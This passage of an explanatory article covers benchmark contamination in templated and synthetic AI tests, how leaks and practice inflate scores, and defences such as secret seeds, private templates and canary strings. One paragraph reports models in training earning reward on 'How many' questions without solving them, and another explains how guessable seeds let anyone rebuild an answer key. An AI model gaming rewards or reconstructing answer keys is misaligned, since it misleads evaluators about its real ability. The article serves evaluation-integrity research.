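| Real, from 2022 | 2026 | 65.9 | 72.2 |
| Generated | 2022 | 64.7 | 70.5 |
| Generated | 2026 | 61.9 | 70.1 |

Mistral on its own did six points worse on the generated facts with their original dates. With the same year in both sets of texts, the gap was three to four points, so a third to a half of the original difference came from the dates. The dates hardly affected the larger system, which did 2.8 points worse on the generated facts. On texts with several facts, the difference was about one point, and for exact matches it was not statistically significant.

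These results are consistent with fact contamination, but the generated facts may also have been harder to extract because they were odd. A rule-based program can produce a transfer that no club would make, and a model may extract it less accurately whether or not it has seen the real transfers. A closed-book test of the 2022 facts would help, because if Mistral couldn't recall them, contamination could not explain why it extracted them better. The study is also small and focuses on one old model.

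The effect of dates matters for renamed worlds too. In SynthWorlds, Yardley Raleth Quor receives an award in 2043, and many other pages have future dates. Some of the knowledge advantage may therefore come from models doing worse with strange dates, though probably not much, since the advantage disappeared when models had the right pages.

Amalvy and Huang found no problems in 30 texts with one fact, but only 41 of 50 texts with several facts were logically consistent. One of their published examples, a news report dated 2 January 2026, describes events from 6 to 10 January in the past tense.

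Generated facts about the future are useful only for a limited time. By December 2026, nearly all the dates in this set had passed, and a model trained late in the year may know which club a player really joined. The generated fact then contradicts the model's knowledge, just as a changed birthplace for Dante does. Generating a new set for a later year solves this cheaply, since Llama's texts for the whole 2026 set cost $9.88.

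## What happens when a model is trained on templated text?

Test text can enter a model's training data by accident, when a developer collects web pages that contain it, or on purpose, when a developer uses the test's generator to make practice material. Researchers also teach models invented facts to study how models store knowledge, and the results help predict how a leak would affect a score.

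### How a fixed test leaks

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem describes a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects, and a program checks the model's fix by running tests on it. The original fixes are public, and many model developers train on the projects' code. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the set and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

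OpenAI's first clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend 15 turns on each problem prompting GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details. All three reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID.

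This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points that added to their scores. To measure the effect, *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of otherwise identical models and planted test items from several benchmarks in the training data of one model in each pair. Each item appeared between 0 and 256 times, chosen at random. Models began to memorise items after a single copy, but the planted items gave little or no help with unseen items from the same benchmarks.

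Memorising test items could also lower accuracy on variants of them. Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two possible fillers, and some have a near-identical twin with the opposite answer. Models did worse on the twins of items planted in the training data than on unseen items. When the researchers planted items as multiple-choice questions and then tested them as blanks to fill, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. On this evidence, a few leaked copies of a fixed test help mainly with the same items in the same format.

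### What a new world prevents

Gong and colleagues say PhantomWiki resists memorisation because an evaluator can use a new world for each evaluation, but they left testing this claim experimentally and proving it formally to future work.

The claim hardly needs an experiment for leaked sentences, because a model that memorised every article about one world would have learned nothing true about the next. It might even have learned something false, because the generator draws names from a pool of 15 million and can reuse them. If a world of a million people leaked and names were drawn evenly, about 33 people in a new world of 500 would share a name with someone in the leaked world but have a different family and job.

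This protection depends on the seed. There are astronomically many possible worlds, but with fixed settings a generator can produce only one per seed. A generator that accepts 32-bit seeds can make about 4.3 billion worlds. At three seconds for a world of 1,000 people, one machine would need about 400 years to generate them all, and a thousand machines would need about five months. An evaluator who uses the seeds 1, 2 and 3 has much less protection, because anyone who guesses them and the settings can rebuild the articles, questions and answer key in seconds.

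The seed should be long and random, and it should stay secret until the test is over. Testing a model on a company's servers sends the company all the questions and articles, so it is safest to treat a world as public after its first use.

None of this prevents practice, because Gong and colleagues have published their generator as a free software package.

### Practice with the generator

Two later studies, by teams that include several of PhantomWiki's creators, trained models on the generator's output. The studies aimed to improve the models, but their results also show how such training affects test scores.

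Kabra, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and training reinforces the attempts that score best. They trained on 10,000 questions from 31 PhantomWiki worlds and tested on three new worlds. Scores rose at every level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in the training questions. The F1 of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, also rose by 56–131% on five existing sets of multi-hop questions. The gains were less consistent for models with four and seven billion parameters, possibly because memory limits forced the researchers to use worse training settings.

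Part of such a gain can come from learning the answer format. As a control, the researchers rewarded models only for putting their answer between the required tags. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's F1 from 2 to 43 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs. The Qwen3 models already used the tags and gained little.

The study's clearest example of an inflated score comes from GSM-∞, a generator that uses templates to turn random chains of arithmetic into school mathematics problems. The researchers trained two models on these problems in two ways, by having them copy worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, then tested them on new problems from the generator and on HotpotQA.

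| Model | Training | New GSM-∞ problems (accuracy, %) | HotpotQA (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Copying solutions | 77.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Copying solutions | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 66.6 |

After both models were trained to copy solutions, the smaller one matched the larger one on new GSM-∞ problems but was still 18 points behind on HotpotQA. It beat the untrained larger model by 64 points on GSM-∞ while trailing it by 19 on HotpotQA. An evaluator who tested the models only on problems generated with a new seed would have ranked them wrongly for most purposes. Reinforcement learning improved both models on both tests, so training on generated problems can also teach a skill that helps on other tests.

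HotpotQA isn't an ideal comparison, however, because it tests reading while GSM-∞ tests arithmetic. Testing on school math problems written by people would better show how much of the 75-point gain came from familiarity with the generator.

Kabra, Selvam and colleagues trained four small models as search agents on about 55,000 questions in a PhantomWiki world of 1,000 people. The table shows each model's F1 on questions about natural text before and after training. FRAMES contains harder questions that take two to 15 steps. The two SynthWorlds columns cover Gu and colleagues' matching worlds, one with real names and one with invented names.

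| Model | HotpotQA | FRAMES | SynthWorlds, real names | SynthWorlds, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 60.9 | 12.6 → 27.4 | 17.7 → 34.6 | 9.9 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 → 64.1 | 16.2 → 35.4 | 23.6 → 39.1 | 15.6 → 40.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 → 55.8 | 6.8 → 23.4 | 8.6 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 27.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36.1 → 47.6 | 14.1 → 21.6 | 17.3 → 26.7 | 10.3 → 18.3 |

Every model improved on every set, although the training text contained no real facts and very few sentence forms. Some of the improvement may again be due to format, especially for Llama, which started very low. Training on the invented world also closed the performance gap between real and invented names for the two Qwen models, but the gap hardly changed for the other two.

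For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on an equal number of real questions about Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-3B then averaged 56.7 on three question sets based on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia, compared with 52.2 after training on the invented world, but the gap between its scores on real and invented names widened from 8 to 11 points.

The study also offers some evidence on PhantomWiki's untested claim. After training, the agents did as well in a new world of the same size as in the world they had trained in, so they had gained nothing useful from its particular facts. But the training method updated the model only on its own searches and answers, not on the text of the articles. In an ordinary leak, a model learns to predict the articles word by word and might remember more of the facts, though this would matter only if someone used the leaked world again.

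Training can also teach a model the quirks of the text generator. According to Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, PhantomWiki's question sampler disproportionately picks people at the edges of the graph as answers, such as those with few friends. They replaced the sampler and dropped the "How many" questions, because models in training can easily find ways to earn the reward on those questions without solving them. Both quirks are the same in every world, so generating a new world from a different seed doesn't remove them.

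A quirk can also carry over to natural questions. The agents that had learned to find an article by searching for a rare attribute began pasting whole questions into the search tool. For example, when asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", an agent trained without the rare attributes first found that the performer was Julian Lennon and then that the song was "Hey Jude". An agent trained with them searched for the whole question and five close variants, and gave the wrong song.

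Neither study separates the effect of familiar wording from the rest of the gain, because neither tested the trained models on the same worlds with different templates. Diallo and Zouaq's test with held-out templates is too small to settle the question. The researchers could estimate the effect with little extra work by rendering one new world with both the old templates and new ones. The estimate would be the difference between the trained model's scores on the two versions, minus the same difference for the untrained model.

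### Facts taught in a single wording

Leaked facts can directly raise a model's score on a closed-book test only if the model can retrieve them when asked. To test when this happens, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. They then trained small models from scratch on biographies of these people so that they controlled all the training data.

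Each biography has six sentences, and a program picks one of about 50 templates for each sentence. In one example, the first sentence gives Anya Briar Forger's birth date as October 2, 1996, and the second is "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ."

In the basic version, each person has one biography, and the facts always come in the same order. The researchers trained a model on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people (for example, "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"). They then tested it on questions about the other half, counting only exact answers as correct.

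With one biography per person, the models could recite the text but could answer almost none of the new questions. In some settings accuracy was 0%. Larger models, longer training and other ways of teaching the models to answer questions didn't help. The templates differed from person to person, so the whole set had many wordings, but each fact appeared in only one.

Accuracy rose sharply when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text about each person, by writing several biographies with different templates, shuffling the sentences, or repeating the full name instead of using "she". They attribute the difference to where the model stores a fact. They trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal activations at each word, and could read a person's facts at the name when the text varied, but found them spread over the other words of the biography when it didn't.

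In the example, if "Princeton" always comes after the same name, birthday and phrase, a model can learn to predict it from all of them together. The question contains only the name, so most of the cues are missing. If the order changes from one biography to the next, the name is the only cue that always comes before "Princeton".

The models did much better when the questions were in the training data from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on everyone's biographies mixed with questions about half of the people. Even with one biography per person, these models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. The figure was 77.7% when a language model had written the biographies in a more natural style. The next part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), confirms that varied wording matters less with this mixed training.

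A published test usually contains both documents and questions, so a model trained on a leaked templated test would get something close to the mixed training that worked. Judging by these experiments, a leak of the articles alone would help the model less.

The near-zero scores probably don't apply to large commercial models. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote varied biographies for some people, whom they called celebrities, and one biography for each of the others. Accuracy rose significantly for the others too. Large models are trained on text that describes huge numbers of real people in many wordings and includes many questions and answers. A single leaked sentence about Lise Brell's job may therefore be easier for them to retrieve than for a small model trained on only one biography per person.

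### From a taught fact to other questions

Later studies have taught models invented or changed facts and tested how far the effect spreads.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that repeated leaks can teach a model a fact even if most of the copies are wrong. They took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, gave the entities invented names, and simulated a group of writers who each believed a different version of the facts. Each writer produced paragraphs of sentences like "The [relation] of [subject] is [object].", and they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on all of these paragraphs. When 100 writers each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed over 80% correctly.

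A model can learn true facts from text that contains errors if the errors are scattered. Each true fact occurs in the work of about 20 writers, while any particular false version occurs in the work of only a few, so a model that gives its most likely answer will usually give the true one. Leaked copies of an answer key could have the same effect, even with many random mistakes, if enough of them circulated. The test sentences had the same form as the training sentences, so the result doesn't show that the model could answer the same questions if they were worded differently.

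A change of language is an extreme change of wording. When Oji and colleagues deleted every Persian sentence about the subjects of their test facts, most facts the model had learned in English didn't transfer to Persian. Transfer was better for subjects that were common in the English data, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model needs to be trained on a fact in varied text. The models were small, though, so this is weak evidence about larger ones.

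It is harder for a model to reason with a fact from its training data than to repeat it. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) added synthetic text that chained two or three facts to a model's training data. The model could then answer questions such as whether two cities are in the same country, which it had failed when trained on less of this text. It improved much more on the kinds of combination it had been trained on than on others. Leaked single facts may therefore raise scores on a closed-book test of multi-hop questions only a little, while leaked worked chains may raise them a lot.

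*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changed facts inside 13 existing models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. It turned a graph into six types of templated multiple-choice questions, including direct, reversed and multi-hop questions and questions about facts that should have stayed the same. For example, if a model learns that Lyon is the capital of France, its answers about the Eiffel Tower's location should change to match.

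The changes spread unevenly. Editing a broad concept near the top of the graph often altered related facts that should have stayed the same, and teaching a change with more examples could make a model contradict itself. Luo and colleagues mostly used a method that rewrites chosen weights directly, so the effects might differ if text from a test with changed facts accidentally got into training. Even then, the damage might extend beyond the changed facts.

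The effect of a leak on a closed-book score depends on the form of the leak. A single templated sentence may not raise the score if the test words the fact differently. Several wordings of the same fact, or the fact together with questions, are much more likely to raise it. One leaked sentence is therefore not proof of an inflated score, and a leak can still inflate the score after an evaluator rewords the test.

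### What each defence blocks

Several defences are available to someone who runs a test generator, and each leaves a different gap.

| Defence | Leaked sentences and answers | Practice on the same templates | Practice on the same relations and question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| New world from a secret seed | Blocks them | No effect | No effect |
| Private templates | Weakens them | Blocks it until the templates leak | No effect |
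| Changed rules | Blocks answers that depend on the rule | Little effect | Weakens it |
| New generator | Blocks them | Blocks it until others copy the generator | Weakens it |
| Passwords and canary strings | Reduces accidental leaks | No effect | No effect |

A canary string is a unique marker in a test file that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly with these strings and password-protecting published test files. Both measures depend on the developers' cooperation, and neither helps when someone runs a public generator and posts the output without the marker.

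Filtering by content is also harder than it seems. In one version of their experiment, Oji and colleagues removed only the Persian sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. This cut 0.61% of the text, but the model could still learn some of the facts from the remaining text.

Private templates can reveal contamination as well as limit it. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 templates and publishes a random half of them. An uncontaminated model should score about the same on both halves, while a model trained on the published templates should score higher on those. With ten questions per template and a correlation of 0.2 within templates, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so only a gap of 15 points or more would be convincing. Asking about each fact in both a public and a private wording would make the comparison more precise.

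Changing the rules makes some practised habits useless. The prompt could define an invented relation, for example by stating that a "marren" is a sibling of a friend. The generator needs only one extra rule to compute the answers:

```
marren(X, Y) :- friend(X, A), sibling(A, Y).
```

In the Brell world, Pim Tarro's friend is Oren and Oren's sister is Lise Brell, so Pim's marren is Lise. Practice on nephews and second cousins doesn't teach a model this definition, although practice on following chains of relations still helps. A stricter version of the test gives a familiar word a new meaning, so a model that relies on the old meaning answers incorrectly. It also penalises models that have never seen text from the generator, because they learned the word's usual meaning from ordinary text.

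A new generator, with its own world, relations and question forms, protects best against contamination, but it takes the most work and introduces new faults. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, because the same probing had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the newer set's tasks were broken. A new generator needs checking before anyone relies on it, and running the old and new generators on the same models for a while would show whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the test.

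If test items have already leaked into the training data, an evaluator could try to correct the score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers plant some test items in the training data at known rates. The planted items show how much a given number of copies affects the model's answers, and a statistical model uses this to estimate how much of the score on the other items is due to memorization. The paper tries this on the *Hubble* models, using simulated 500-item tests in which 30% of the items had leaked, and compares the corrected scores with those of the twin model that never saw the items.

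The method requires the developer's help and targets fixed tests, where a leaked item is identical to a test item. For a generator, the developer would have to train one of two otherwise identical models on output from some of the templates, then test both on new worlds using all the templates.
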